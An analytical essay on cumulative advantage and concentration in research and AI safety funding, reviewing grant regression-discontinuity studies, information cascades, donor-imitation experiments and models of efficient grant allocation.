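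*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) points out that researchers often take a power law in a network as evidence of preferential attachment. The inference is weak even if one sets merit aside. In *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks*, Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz let a member's chance of gaining a new link rise as k^β, as in the urn, where k is the number of links it already has. One member ends up with nearly all the links if β is above 1, the distribution follows a power law if β is 1, and the tail is thinner if β is below 1. But for β between about 0.8 and 1, the distributions hardly differ for members with up to a thousand links. The most-cited of 783,339 papers had 8,904 citations, which fitted β = 0.86 about as well as it fitted a power law. A list of grant sizes is much shorter than that, too short to show how strongly past grants count. Measuring that requires following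 particular applicants after they win or lose.

### Regression discontinuity and the Dutch grants

The ideal experiment would assign grants by lottery and follow all the applicants for years. Regression discontinuity comes close to this without a lottery. Many funders rank applications by score and fund them from the top until the money runs out, so researchers can compare the applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. The two groups have almost the same scores and should be about equally good on average, but only one gets the grant. If their later careers differ sharply, the grant is the likely cause.

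The method works because scores near a cutoff contain a lot of chance. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Haining Wang, 2026) summarises an analysis of 2,705 Australian applications, 620 of which won funding. Of the winners, 59% would have lost under some draws of reviewers, and only 9% of all the applications won under every draw. The method's main weakness is that it measures the effect only for people near the cutoff. A rejection that would end a marginal applicant's career might barely affect an outstanding applicant, or the reverse.

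Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied the main source of grants for young scientists in the Netherlands. The programme had awarded €2.4 billion to 3,660 people since 2000. Its early-career grant, the Veni, is worth €250,000. Every winner has a higher score than every loser in the same competition, so the cutoff is unusually sharp. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers and followed them through four later competitions, two Dutch and two European.

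After four years, the narrow winners had received on average €40,000 more than the narrow losers. After eight years, the gap was about €180,000, not counting the Veni itself, and the winners had received more than twice as much as the losers. Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a Dutch mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. By 2018, 28% of the winners and 19% of the losers were full professors.

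Talent explains these gaps poorly. If it were the cause, prospects should improve somewhat with each step up the ranking. Instead, they jumped only at the cutoff, and neighbouring groups on the same side of it did not differ. The best and worst applicants in the study ended up about €450,000 apart, and the gap at the cutoff equals 40% of that difference.

Bol and colleagues found no sign that the first grant led narrow winners to do better research, which could have justified their later grants. Publications, citations and the h-index, which combines the two, showed no jump at the cutoff. At least three other explanations remain: reviewers may be impressed by the earlier award, winners may have more time to write a good proposal, and losers may stop trying.

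Some narrow losers stopped applying. Only 40% of them applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners, and the difference was not due to losers leaving academia or the country. Among those who applied, 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded, so 10% of all narrow losers and 26% of all narrow winners won the grant. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won, which would have closed 5 points of the 16-point gap. If the additional applicants had succeeded at the winners' rate instead, that would have closed 8 points. Discouragement therefore explains about a third to a half of the Dutch effect, and something that happened after people applied explains the rest.

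### A replication with six funders

In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (2025), Traag and colleagues repeated the test with 109,624 applications to 14 programmes of six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom. Most of these programmes had no strict cutoff, because panels discussed the applications after scoring them. The team therefore estimated the score at which an application became more likely than not to win, and compared the five winners and five losers closest to that score in each competition.

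Among all applicants, 26% of those who had won early-career funding won a later grant, compared with 15% of those who had not. Among applicants near the funding threshold, the gap was smaller, at 20% compared with 18%.

| Applicants | Early winners who won again | Early losers who won later |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, near the cutoff (Bol and colleagues) | 26% | 10% |
| Six funders, all applicants | 26% | 15% |
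| Six funders, near the threshold | 20% | 18% |
| Luxembourg National Research Fund, near the threshold | 46% | 14% |
| Austrian Science Fund, near the threshold | 19% | 15% |
| Canadian Institutes of Health Research, near the threshold | 38% | 50% |

The second and third rows show that the rival explanation accounts for most of the 11-point gap among all applicants. Between people of similar quality, the gap is only two or three points. Even that smaller gap is uncertain, because the team reports p = 0.087, which in its method means a probability of about 9% that early winners near the threshold had no real advantage.

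To study applicants far from the funding threshold, Traag and colleagues built a statistical model to infer each applicant's quality from citations and review scores and estimate the effect of winning a grant. In the model, an applicant of average quality has a 36% chance of applying again within five years after winning and a 29% chance after losing. Earlier winners did not get better review scores. If anything, their scores were slightly worse, though this result depended on the model's assumptions. The advantage therefore came from more applications rather than higher scores. In the Netherlands, more applications explained only part of the advantage.

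If rejected applicants stop applying because they underestimate their chances, a funder could reduce cumulative advantage by telling them how close they came. Bol and colleagues proposed this, as did Traag in *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science*, an announcement by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), where he works. If reviewers were favouring past winners, better feedback would do little.

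The replication probably overestimates the effect because it follows people only within one funder, so someone who lost in Austria and then won a European grant counts as never having won. Bol and colleagues partly avoided this by including the European competitions, which makes their much larger effect harder to dismiss. The Dutch programme's dominance may not explain the size of that effect, even though a young Dutch scientist who misses a Veni has few equivalents to turn to. Luxembourg and Austria each have one main funder, but the gap is very large in Luxembourg and small near the threshold in Austria.

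The journal *eLife* published three reviews alongside the replication. One reviewer called the evidence for the Matthew effect "very strong and convincing". That seems generous for the comparison near the threshold, where the gap is two points. It seems fairer for the model, in which earlier winners applied more often at every funder but one under a wide range of assumptions. Another reviewer noted that the paper does not explain why the Austrian results showed the opposite pattern among all applicants, where 16% of early winners won a later grant, compared with 23% of early losers.

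Evidence from the British Medical Research Council points in the same direction. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, found that successful applicants of both sexes later secured more research money than unsuccessful ones. Women who won funding were also cited more than women who did not, but funding made no significant difference to men's output or citations. The study used propensity scores to reweight applicants so that winners and losers matched on their recorded characteristics. It did not compare applicants on either side of a funding cutoff, so reviewers may have seen strengths in the winners that the records do not show. The study therefore supports the existence of a funding gap but is weaker evidence of its cause.

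*Science Utopia?* (2026) used language models to simulate 500 researchers competing for grants over six years. Every applicant near the cutoff applied again, whether they had won or lost, and narrow winners gained no detectable advantage in later funding. This is the expected result if cumulative advantage depends on losers giving up, but the estimate is imprecise, and language models may not respond to rejection as people do.

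### Does early failure make researchers better?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019), a well-known study, seems to contradict all this. It compared junior scientists who narrowly won a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005 with those who narrowly missed one. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years. A near miss raised the chance of permanently leaving the NIH system by more than 10 percentage points. Yet the near-miss scientists who stayed did better than the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

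The near-miss group received $0.27 million less per person from the NIH in the first five years, but this difference also disappeared in the next five. In the Netherlands, the funding gap was still growing after eight years. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the American comparison covers only people who remained active, while the Dutch one includes those who gave up and received nothing.

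Wang and colleagues considered two explanations for the near-miss group's better papers. Failure might teach people something or strengthen their resolve, or it might drive out weaker researchers, so that the survivors look better although nobody improved. To test the second explanation, they removed the winners with the fewest highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same proportion of people. This favored the remaining winners, but the near-miss group still performed better, and they concluded that selection could not fully explain the difference.

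Traag and colleagues showed why this correction may not be enough. In a hypothetical case, 100 winners and 100 losers go on to do equally good research, with scores spread evenly from 1 to 100 in each group. Only the 30 losers with the best scores apply again, and they average about 85. Forty winners apply again regardless of their scores, and they average about 50. Removing the weakest ten of those winners makes the groups equal in size but raises the winners' average only to about 63. The losers still appear far better, even though rejection improved no one, because those who reapplied all come from the top of their group, while the remaining winners include many average researchers.

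The replication data fit this account. Among applicants near the threshold who later reapplied, the losers' papers from between the two applications were cited more than the winners'. The difference disappeared when the comparison also included those who hadn't reapplied. One of the *eLife* reviewers added that the setback effect seemed to come from the Austrian funder alone.

This doesn't fully refute the American finding. Wang and colleagues got the same result when they counted everyone who kept publishing, and the survivors in the two groups had similar records before the decision. But people may decide whether to reapply based on how their work goes afterward, which earlier records would not show. Selection is the simpler explanation, and there is little reason to expect a good research group to improve because it was turned down.

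### How strong the effect is, and whether it applies to AI safety

Early success raises the chance of later funding, but the size of the effect varies widely between funders. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, an early grant multiplied the chance of a later one by about 2.6 in the Netherlands and by about 1.1 across the other six funders. The larger study should get more weight, so a moderate effect is the better guess for an average funder, with much of it due to people who stop applying. Differences between researchers seem to explain most of the tendency for the same people to keep winning.

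These studies measure how one early grant affects a person's chances of getting the next. None of them shows that cumulative advantage created the high inequality found in science as a whole. To tell whether a field is heading towards equal shares, lasting inequality or a near-monopoly, researchers would also need to know how much the second, fifth and tenth grants add. In the urn model, β describes the effect of the whole sequence of grants, while these studies cover only the first.

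The effect would carry over to AI safety only if rejection led groups to give up, or if a grant impressed later funders more than the work deserved. Both are plausible. A Dutch scientist who misses a Veni usually still has a university job, but a new nonprofit that fails to raise money may have to close and so be unable to reapply. In the Dutch data, earlier winners won later awards more often than earlier losers, but the awards were about the same size. Unlike an individual researcher, a nonprofit can grow and ask for ten times as much at its next renewal, so an early grant could also lead to larger ones.

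Other features of the field could weaken the effect. A group that one funder turns down can try others, though this would help less if funders copy each other's decisions. Experiments in other settings have found evidence of such copying. Coefficient Giving looks for grantees itself, so it can approach a group that has stopped applying. A grant may also improve a young organisation's work by paying for staff it could not otherwise hire. Its later grants would then reflect better work rather than cumulative advantage at equal merit.

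Nobody can settle this from the published record, because AI safety funders announce their grants but few publish the applications they reject. A funder that seeks out its own grantees may not have a ranked list of rejected candidates. The problem is common in other fields too. Haining Wang found only one release of individual reviewers' votes on unfunded grant applications. It covered 239 Swiss proposals and had no data on what happened to them afterwards, so he used rejected papers from a machine-learning conference for his study instead.

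A fund with open applications and numerical scores could run the test privately. It would need nearly 90 applicants who narrowly won funding and as many who narrowly missed it to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the Dutch one at the 5% significance level. Several funds could reach that number together. To detect an effect as small as the difference between 20% and 18%, it would need about 6,000 of each, which is probably more organisations than have ever applied for AI safety money.

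## Imitation among donors and the public

A research group that one funder rejects has a real second chance only if the next funder judges it independently. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes the same problem at academic journals. A referee who learns that another journal rejected a paper should lean towards rejecting it too, because he can't judge its quality perfectly and the earlier referee may have noticed something he missed. A third referee who learns of both rejections should lean further towards rejection, even if nobody involved cares about fitting in.

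### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people rationally ignore their own information and copy earlier decisions. Banerjee (1992) independently developed the idea in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and showed that the outcome is inefficient.

Suppose a new research group is equally likely to be good or useless, and donors decide one after another whether to give it a fixed sum. Each donor has a private impression of the group that is right 70% of the time. Donors can see who gave before them but not why. They give if they think the group is more likely to be good than useless, and toss a coin if they think the chances are equal.

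1. The first donor follows her own impression. Suppose she gives.
2. The second donor can tell that the first had a favourable impression. If his is favourable too, he gives. If it is unfavourable, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he also gives.
3. From these two gifts, the third donor works out that the group has a 75% chance of being good. An unfavourable impression of her own would lower this only to 57%, so she gives whatever she thinks.
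4. The fourth donor learns nothing from the third gift, for that very reason. He is in the same position as the third donor and also gives, as does everyone after him.

If the first two donors refuse, everyone after them refuses. If they disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third donor is in the same position as the first. The chance that a cascade has begun is 79% after two donors and 96% after four.

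With these numbers, donors end up in the wrong cascade 25% of the time, giving to a useless group or refusing a good one. That is only slightly better than a single donor acting alone, who would be wrong 30% of the time. If eleven donors instead told each other their impressions and followed the majority, they would be wrong 8% of the time.

| Accuracy of each donor's impression | Chance of a wrong cascade | Chance that a majority of eleven is wrong |
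|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 6% | Below 0.1% |

Cascades are also easy to break. The hundredth donor can learn no more from earlier gifts than the third could. If someone then published an unfavourable evaluation that was only as reliable as one donor's impression, donors with doubts of their own would stop giving. In the urn model of cumulative advantage, by contrast, each further grant to the leader increases its advantage.

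A respected funder can start a cascade alone. If the first donor is right 80% of the time and everyone else 70%, the second donor should copy the first even if their own impression of the group is unfavourable, and so should every later donor. The group's funding then depends on one judgement, which is wrong 20% of the time.

Cascades are less likely in real grantmaking than in this example. Funders choose how much to give, which reveals more than a yes or no. They can also talk to one another and explain their decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues compared their model with one in which people see earlier signals as well as earlier actions, and found that enough contrary evidence eventually changes everyone's behaviour. A published explanation is therefore a better guide for other donors than a published list of grantees and amounts.

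### The Music Lab experiment

Outside the model, people might copy more or less than they should. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this with songs by 48 unknown bands. The study's website, Music Lab, attracted 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, who could listen to the songs, rate them and download them for free.

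The researchers assigned a fifth of the participants to choose independently, seeing only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the others at random into eight "worlds", where participants also saw how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero, so the same market could develop eight separate times.

They ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world in each run. In the first run, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, participants who could see the download counts also saw the songs ranked by downloads.

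In both runs, all eight worlds had a higher Gini coefficient for downloads than the independent group. Success was also harder to predict, in that a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

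Rosen's superstar model can explain the inequality but not the unpredictability. If buyers know who is best, the same performers should win in every world. When people copy one another, a large audience is weaker evidence of quality, and because we see only one history, the winner's success seems more inevitable than it was.

Inequality was higher when the list ranked songs by downloads. Participants may have put more trust in download counts that were more prominent, but they listened to fewer than four of the 48 songs on average, so the ranking probably also affected which songs they heard. Donors have limited time too, and may never examine a group that nobody else has funded. The comparison between the two runs is less reliable than the comparison between worlds, because the runs recruited different people. Women were 36% of participants in the first run and 74% in the second.

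### Experiments with real donations

People give up almost nothing when they choose a free song, so their choices are weak evidence of how they give away money. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes field experiments that the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt, a co-author of the Dutch grant study, ran with other colleagues in four online communities. In each community, the researchers gave an early success to randomly chosen people or projects and compared them with the rest.

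| Community | Early success | Later result without it | Later result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter, 200 new fundraising projects | A donation | 39% attracted another donor | 70% attracted another donor |
| Epinions, 305 new product reviews | A rating of "very helpful" | 11.4 further positive ratings | 14.9 further positive ratings |
| Change.org, 200 new petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 further signatures | 2.32 further signatures |

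The fourth experiment involved 521 of Wikipedia's most productive editors. The researchers gave some of them an award, and a month later those editors had received noticeably more awards from fellow editors than the others had. Of the experiments, only the one on petitions had a result too uncertain to rule out chance.

A second Kickstarter experiment tested whether larger initial support helps more. Of the projects given nothing, 32% later attracted donations, compared with 74% of those given 1% of their goal by one donor and 87% of those given 4% by four donors. The first donor added 42 percentage points, while the next three together added 13, an increase that could be due to chance.

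These results help fill a gap left by the studies of research grants, which measured only the effect of a first success. In the urn model with strictly proportional reinforcement (β = 1), a project with four donors would receive new donations four times as fast as a project with one. If the projects were otherwise alike and the one with a single donor had a 74% chance of further donations, the one with four would have a chance above 99%. The observed chance was 87%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.3, at which shares even out in the long run.

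That estimate is rough because some projects appeal to nobody and would fail however many early donors they had. It is consistent with the researchers' conclusion that cumulative advantage alone may not produce runaway inequality among projects of equal quality.

The uncertain result for petitions led to a larger test. For *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016), van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues posted 400 petitions calling for tax changes to reduce inequality, and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Not counting people who signed several of the petitions, those that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 more, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. The effect was real but tiny, since it took about 150 initial signatures to produce one more.

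The petitions never had enough signatures to reach the website's front page or its list of popular petitions, so the experiment measured only the effect of seeing a higher signature count. It excluded the extra visibility that popular petitions normally get, which may have a larger effect.

A donation is also stronger evidence than a signature because it costs money, which may be why early support helped so much more on Kickstarter. AI safety donors, like Kickstarter's, spend money on plans they can't fully judge. If they behave similarly, a group's first funder should have the largest effect on later donations, and a sixth or seventh should add little.

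### Lead gifts and donors who hold back

Charities often open a campaign by announcing a large gift. This is puzzling if donors already know how good the charity is, because seeing someone else's gift gives them less reason to contribute. *The informational value of sequential fundraising* (Vesterlund, 2002) explains the practice by assuming that donors don't already know the charity's quality. In this model, the first donor can pay to investigate the charity, and the second donor judges its quality from the size of the first gift.

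In a worked example using her formula for donors' preferences, two donors have $300 each. If the charity is good, each donor's satisfaction is the square root of the money they keep plus the square root of the total the charity receives. If it is useless, the total adds nothing.

| Situation | First donor gives | Second donor gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the charity is good and give at the same time | $100 | $100 | $200 |
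| Both know it is good, and the second sees the first's only gift | $0 | $150 | $150 |
| The second is unsure and judges by the first gift | $150 | $75 | $225 |
| Both do what is best for the two of them together | $200 | $200 | $400 |

When both donors know the charity is good, each considers only their own benefit, so together they give half of what would be best for the two of them. The economist Hal Varian showed in 1994 that announcing the first gift makes this worse if the first donor can commit to giving only once. She gives nothing and leaves the second donor to pay. If she can add to her gift later, the second donor won't believe that she will give nothing more, and the total returns to $200.

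If the second donor is unsure of the charity's quality, he will give little unless the first donor convinces him that it is good. A gift of $100 would not convince him, because a first donor who hadn't investigated, and thought the charity equally likely to be good or useless, would gain by bluffing with that much. Such a donor would lose by bluffing with $150, so the second donor can take a gift of that size as evidence and add $75. The charity then receives more than it would if both donors had known its quality from the start.

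*After You* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2003) found that when donors decide who gives first, one stable outcome is that informed donors give before uninformed ones, who then copy them.

In an early test of imitation, the organisers of a telethon in the United States alternated, roughly every 15 minutes, between reading out donors' names and pledges and not doing so. Donations averaged $771 an hour with the announcements. Without them, the average was $412 when local performers were on air and $312 when national performers were. The organisers didn't keep strictly to the schedule and read out more pledges near the end because they could see that doing so raised donations, but Vesterlund reports that the result holds when those last hours are excluded. Viewers may also have given in order to hear their own names.

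Karlan and List (2020), in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, separated the effect of a donor's reputation from the effect of the money. For the study, TechnoServe, a charity that helps poor people build businesses, sent letters to 61,466 people who had never given to it. Every letter promised a match of $2 for each dollar donated. Half credited the match to the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and half to an anonymous donor.

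Naming the foundation raised the share of people who gave from 0.84% to 1.06%, and average donations per letter from $0.31 to $0.44. The effect was about five times as large among people who had already supported poverty charities that the foundation funds, and were therefore more likely to know its work. Giving stayed higher after the matching offer ended.

Karlan and List prefer the explanation that the foundation's support signals quality, but they don't rule out the appeal of a famous name. In a separate survey, 35% of people who learned of the foundation's support rated TechnoServe as high quality, compared with 27% of the others. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they used the full five-point scale. They also cite a university campaign in which students gave more during a matching offer and less afterwards, so the total did not rise.

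Even a convincing lead gift makes other donors hold back somewhat. In the worked example, once the second donor believes the charity is good, he gives 50 cents less for every extra dollar the first gives. The effect of announcing gifts may also depend on how much donors value the cause. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* (Shi, Fabrizi and Lippert, 2025) reports that announcing gifts as they arrive does most to stop donors who value the cause highly from holding back, while secrecy works better for donors who value it less.

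If donors treat a large funder's grant as a sign of quality and give to the same organisations, money gathers in fewer organisations, but each has several funders. If they instead assume the large funder will pay anyway and give elsewhere, money spreads over more organisations, but the large funder's grantees rely more heavily on that funder.

Donors should be more likely to copy a trusted funder when it makes a modest grant to an unknown group, because the grant is evidence of the group's quality and leaves it needing more money. Coefficient Giving investigates before it gives, so its grants should influence donors who can't investigate for themselves. A grant as large as the $160 million for Resolution is also a strong endorsement, but other donors may reasonably conclude that the organisation doesn't need their money.

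FAR.AI's five main supporters may have copied one another, or they may have investigated separately and reached the same conclusion. Telling which happened would require knowing when each one decided and why.

### Public attention after Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning in a post on X that AI could cause human extinction. The post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge in public attention to AI risk, which grew further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

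Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and reached far fewer people. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with posts by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Leike's had 6.1 million views, and Sharma's had about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Coxon's post received about 94% of the three posts' combined views, though the counts cover different lengths of time. Seniority doesn't explain the difference, since Leike had led safety research at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, later won a Nobel Prize.

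Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's audience was more receptive than Sharma's. Polls had shown public opinion turning against new data centres in February and March 2026, around the time of Sharma's resignation and months before Coxon's. Several of Coxon's colleagues still at Anthropic also publicly supported him. One of them, the head of its alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

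Another possible explanation is an information cascade, or what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Either cascade can spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the size of the audience is not evidence that Coxon was right.

View counts are weak evidence of either kind of cascade, because people can see a post without believing it. The counts could equally be high because X showed the post to more people once it was popular, just as Music Lab's ranked list made popular songs more visible. The three resignations also can't be compared like Music Lab's parallel worlds, because public opinion changed between them, so they don't show whether the same post would spread again under the conditions of September 2026.

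Coxon's resignation resembles a lead gift in that it cost him money. He told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and someone who was bluffing would probably have stayed to collect them. That may have made the warning more convincing, but it can't explain why the post first spread, because the interview took place after it had gone viral.

### Attention to a topic and attention to organisations

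The view count of Coxon's post measures attention to one person's warning, not which organisations journalists wrote about, which experts they quoted, or which risks people searched for. Measuring media attention would require counting every mention of each organisation, expert and type of risk in a fixed set of news outlets before and after September 2026, then calculating the share that went to the most mentioned in each category. Search data could separately measure public interest, and citations could measure researchers' interest. The results might well differ, since a group that researchers cite often may rarely appear in the news.

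Likes on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, a crude indicator, suggest that the surge in public attention to the topic did not carry over to an established organisation. The six issues before the one on Coxon's resignation average 40 likes on the newsletter's website, the Coxon issue has 45, and the five after it average 26. Older issues have had longer to collect likes, and many readers never click the button, so this doesn't show that readership fell, but there is no sign of a lasting rise.

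Prestigious journals play much the same role in academic research as the ranked list did in Music Lab. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, studied 144,314 Polish scientists over 30 years and found that the most productive tenth dominated access to the top 10% of journals in every discipline and period. This result partly follows from their measure of productivity, which gives more weight to papers in prestigious journals. The study also doesn't show whether appearing in those journals brought the papers more attention than they would otherwise have received.

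### Does attention bring money?

The Kickstarter and TechnoServe experiments show that information about other donors can increase giving, but not that publicity alone does. In another test that Karlan and List report, Charity Navigator showed visitors a list of charities that fight child malnutrition and told some visitors that the Gates Foundation had chosen those charities. Mentioning the foundation doubled the money raised but did not increase the number of people who gave.

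A direct test in AI safety would compare how donations changed after September 2026 for groups that featured heavily in the coverage and for similar groups that did not. It would need each group's monthly income, excluding grants approved before the resignation. A rise in total giving alone would prove little, because Coefficient Giving was already expanding its grants and the value of AI companies also affects how much donors can give.

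If every view of Coxon's post had raised as much as a TechnoServe letter naming the Gates Foundation, its 115 million views would have brought in about $50 million, less than a third of Coefficient's grant to Resolution. The true figure is almost certainly far lower, because the post did not ask for donations, many views came from people who scrolled past or saw it twice, and TechnoServe wrote to people who already gave to charity.

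Small gifts from the public are therefore unlikely to change how AI safety money is distributed, even after a very large surge in attention. Publicity could matter much more if it leads a few very rich people to start giving or governments to spend more. A new donor of that kind would probably know little about the field, and so would have good reason to look at what Coefficient had already funded when choosing which groups to support.

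## When concentrated funding is efficient

Luck and imitation can both give a few organisations more money than their work deserves. But a funder that knew exactly what every project was worth, and ignored all other donors, might also give most of its money to a few of them. The argument that it should do so has three premises:

1. Projects differ greatly in how much good they do.
2. Funders can partly tell in advance which projects are better.
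3. Returns do not fall too fast as a project gets more money.

If all three are true, a funder does more good by moving money from weaker projects to better ones until an extra dollar would do the same amount of good in each. If projects are about equally good, or if funders can't tell them apart, grants should be about equal. If returns fall very fast, even an outstanding project soon has little use for more money.

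### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) argued that philanthropy may be a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes account for much of the total impact and make up for many failures. He called funding on this basis "hits-based giving". Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, because a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is worth as much, on average, as one that is certain to prevent 500.

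Karnofsky used historical examples as evidence. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky acknowledged that such examples may suffer from survivorship bias, since nobody has counted the failures, but said he had not picked them from a huge number of philanthropists. The examples show that very large successes happen, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted them.

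If funders can't predict which projects will succeed, the rarity of big successes is a reason to spread money. Suppose a hundred projects each have a 1% chance of an enormous success and look identical beforehand. One project may end up doing all the good, but funding all hundred equally was still the best plan. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019), a review of 92 papers, reports that some supporters of smaller grants make a similar argument, treating each grantee as an experiment and reasoning that more experiments mean more chances of a breakthrough. Supporters of larger and smaller grants can agree that impact is heavy-tailed and still disagree about whether funders can predict the big successes.

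*Hits-Based Giving*, Coefficient Giving's current statement of the approach, says one of the funder's most consistent findings is that past performance predicts future performance. Coefficient sometimes offers promising grantees more than they asked for. One of its examples is the biochemist David Baker, whose laboratory it began to support in 2017 and who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Baker was already a leader in his field, which supports the claim about track records, but Coefficient chose the example after he had won. Past success could also predict later success through cumulative advantage, even where past success reveals little about ability.

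*How many hits does hits based giving get*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that if funders select badly, hits-based giving becomes random giving and earns only the average return.

### How much more a better project should get

In the earlier model comparing nonprofits with superstars, a project of quality aᵢ that receives a grant of xᵢ produces value aᵢ × xᵢ^b, and returns fall faster when b is closer to 0. The rule for dividing a fixed budget follows in three steps.

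1. The next dollar for project i adds b × aᵢ × xᵢ^(b − 1).
2. In the best division, that amount is the same for every project. Otherwise the funder could gain by moving a dollar from a project where it adds less to one where it adds more.
3. Setting the amount equal to a common value λ and solving for the grant gives xᵢ = (b × aᵢ / λ)^(1/(1 − b)).

The best grant is therefore proportional to aᵢ^(1/(1 − b)). With b = 0.5, a project three times as good as another should get nine times the money. A funder with $10 million for the two should split it $9 million to $1 million, which produces 10 units of value. Giving everything to the better project produces 9.5 units, which is still more than the 8.9 from an equal split.

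Moderate differences in quality can thus justify very unequal grants. If quality follows a power law with tail exponent k, the optimal grant sizes follow a power law with exponent k × (1 − b), which has a heavier tail. When k is 3 and b is 0.5, the best fifth of projects have 34% of the total quality but should get 58% of the money.

The value λ acts as a bar that the last dollar of every grant has to meet. Coefficient Giving has used such a bar for its work to help people alive today, requiring benefits of roughly 1,000 times the cost. A bar can be hard to apply because funders usually estimate what a whole grant will achieve, not what its last dollar will. With b = 0.5, the last dollar achieves half as much as the average one, so a funder that enlarges a grant until its average return falls to the bar will make it four times as large as it should be.

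Funders can't rely on applicants to correct the mistake. *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (2026) assumes that grant recipients always prefer more money, whatever the quality of their project. In its model, the funder gives better projects more at the start but less after a bad review. Weak projects are more likely to get bad reviews, so an applicant who exaggerates a project's quality risks getting less later.

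### Noisy estimates

Real funders can only estimate aᵢ. A project that looks outstanding is usually both good and overestimated, so funders should move each estimate part of the way towards the average.

How far funders should concentrate their money depends on the reliability of their estimates, r, which is the share of the variation in estimates that reflects real differences between projects. If quality and errors both follow lognormal distributions, a project that looks three times as good as another is on average only 3^r times as good. The best grant is then proportional to the estimate raised to the power r/(1 − b). The table shows how many times as much money the better-looking project should get.

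| Reliability of estimates | b = 0.25 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 4.3 | 9 | 243 |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 3 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 0 (worthless) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If b = 0.5 and half of the variation is due to error, the efficient funding ratio between two projects falls from nine to one to three to one. The case for concentration therefore depends at least as much on how well the funder judges projects as on how unequal the projects are.

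Reviewers of ordinary science do not seem to be very good judges. *Rethinking Resource Allocation in Science* (2019) calls peer review's ability to pick out the most productive proposals "surprisingly low", although it also rejects equal grants for everyone. More opinions help if they are independent. Averaging four estimates, each with a reliability of 0.25, gives a reliability of 0.57, and with b = 0.5 the better-looking project should then get 3.5 times as much money as the other, instead of 1.7 times. Karnofsky wanted as few people as possible to decide on each grant, because compromises rarely produce extraordinary bets. A funder can get both benefits by collecting separate estimates and letting one person decide.

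Coefficient suspects that its estimates are more often too high than too low. If it overrated every project by the same factor, the best division of a fixed budget wouldn't change. But its optimism is probably greatest for speculative projects, which have the least evidence to correct it, and those projects would then get too much funding. Coefficient treats its optimism as a practical reason to favour safer grants.

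### Returns to funding in Quebec

Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, compared the grants and publications of 12,720 researchers in Quebec between 1998 and 2012. They fitted a line to the logarithms of funding and output in each field. A slope of 0.25 means that a researcher with 10% more funding typically produces about 2.5% more output. A few outliers strongly influenced the lines, so the team also fitted them without those researchers.

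| Field | Papers | Papers, without outliers | Highly cited papers | Highly cited papers, without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 1.22 |
| Social sciences | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

A slope equals b only if funding is unrelated to quality. If better researchers get more money, they produce more both because they are better and because they have more money, so the slope is steeper than b. Using these slopes as b would then overstate how much more money a better project deserves. In the natural sciences, a project three times as good would appear to deserve five times the money with the outliers included, and nearly two million times without them.

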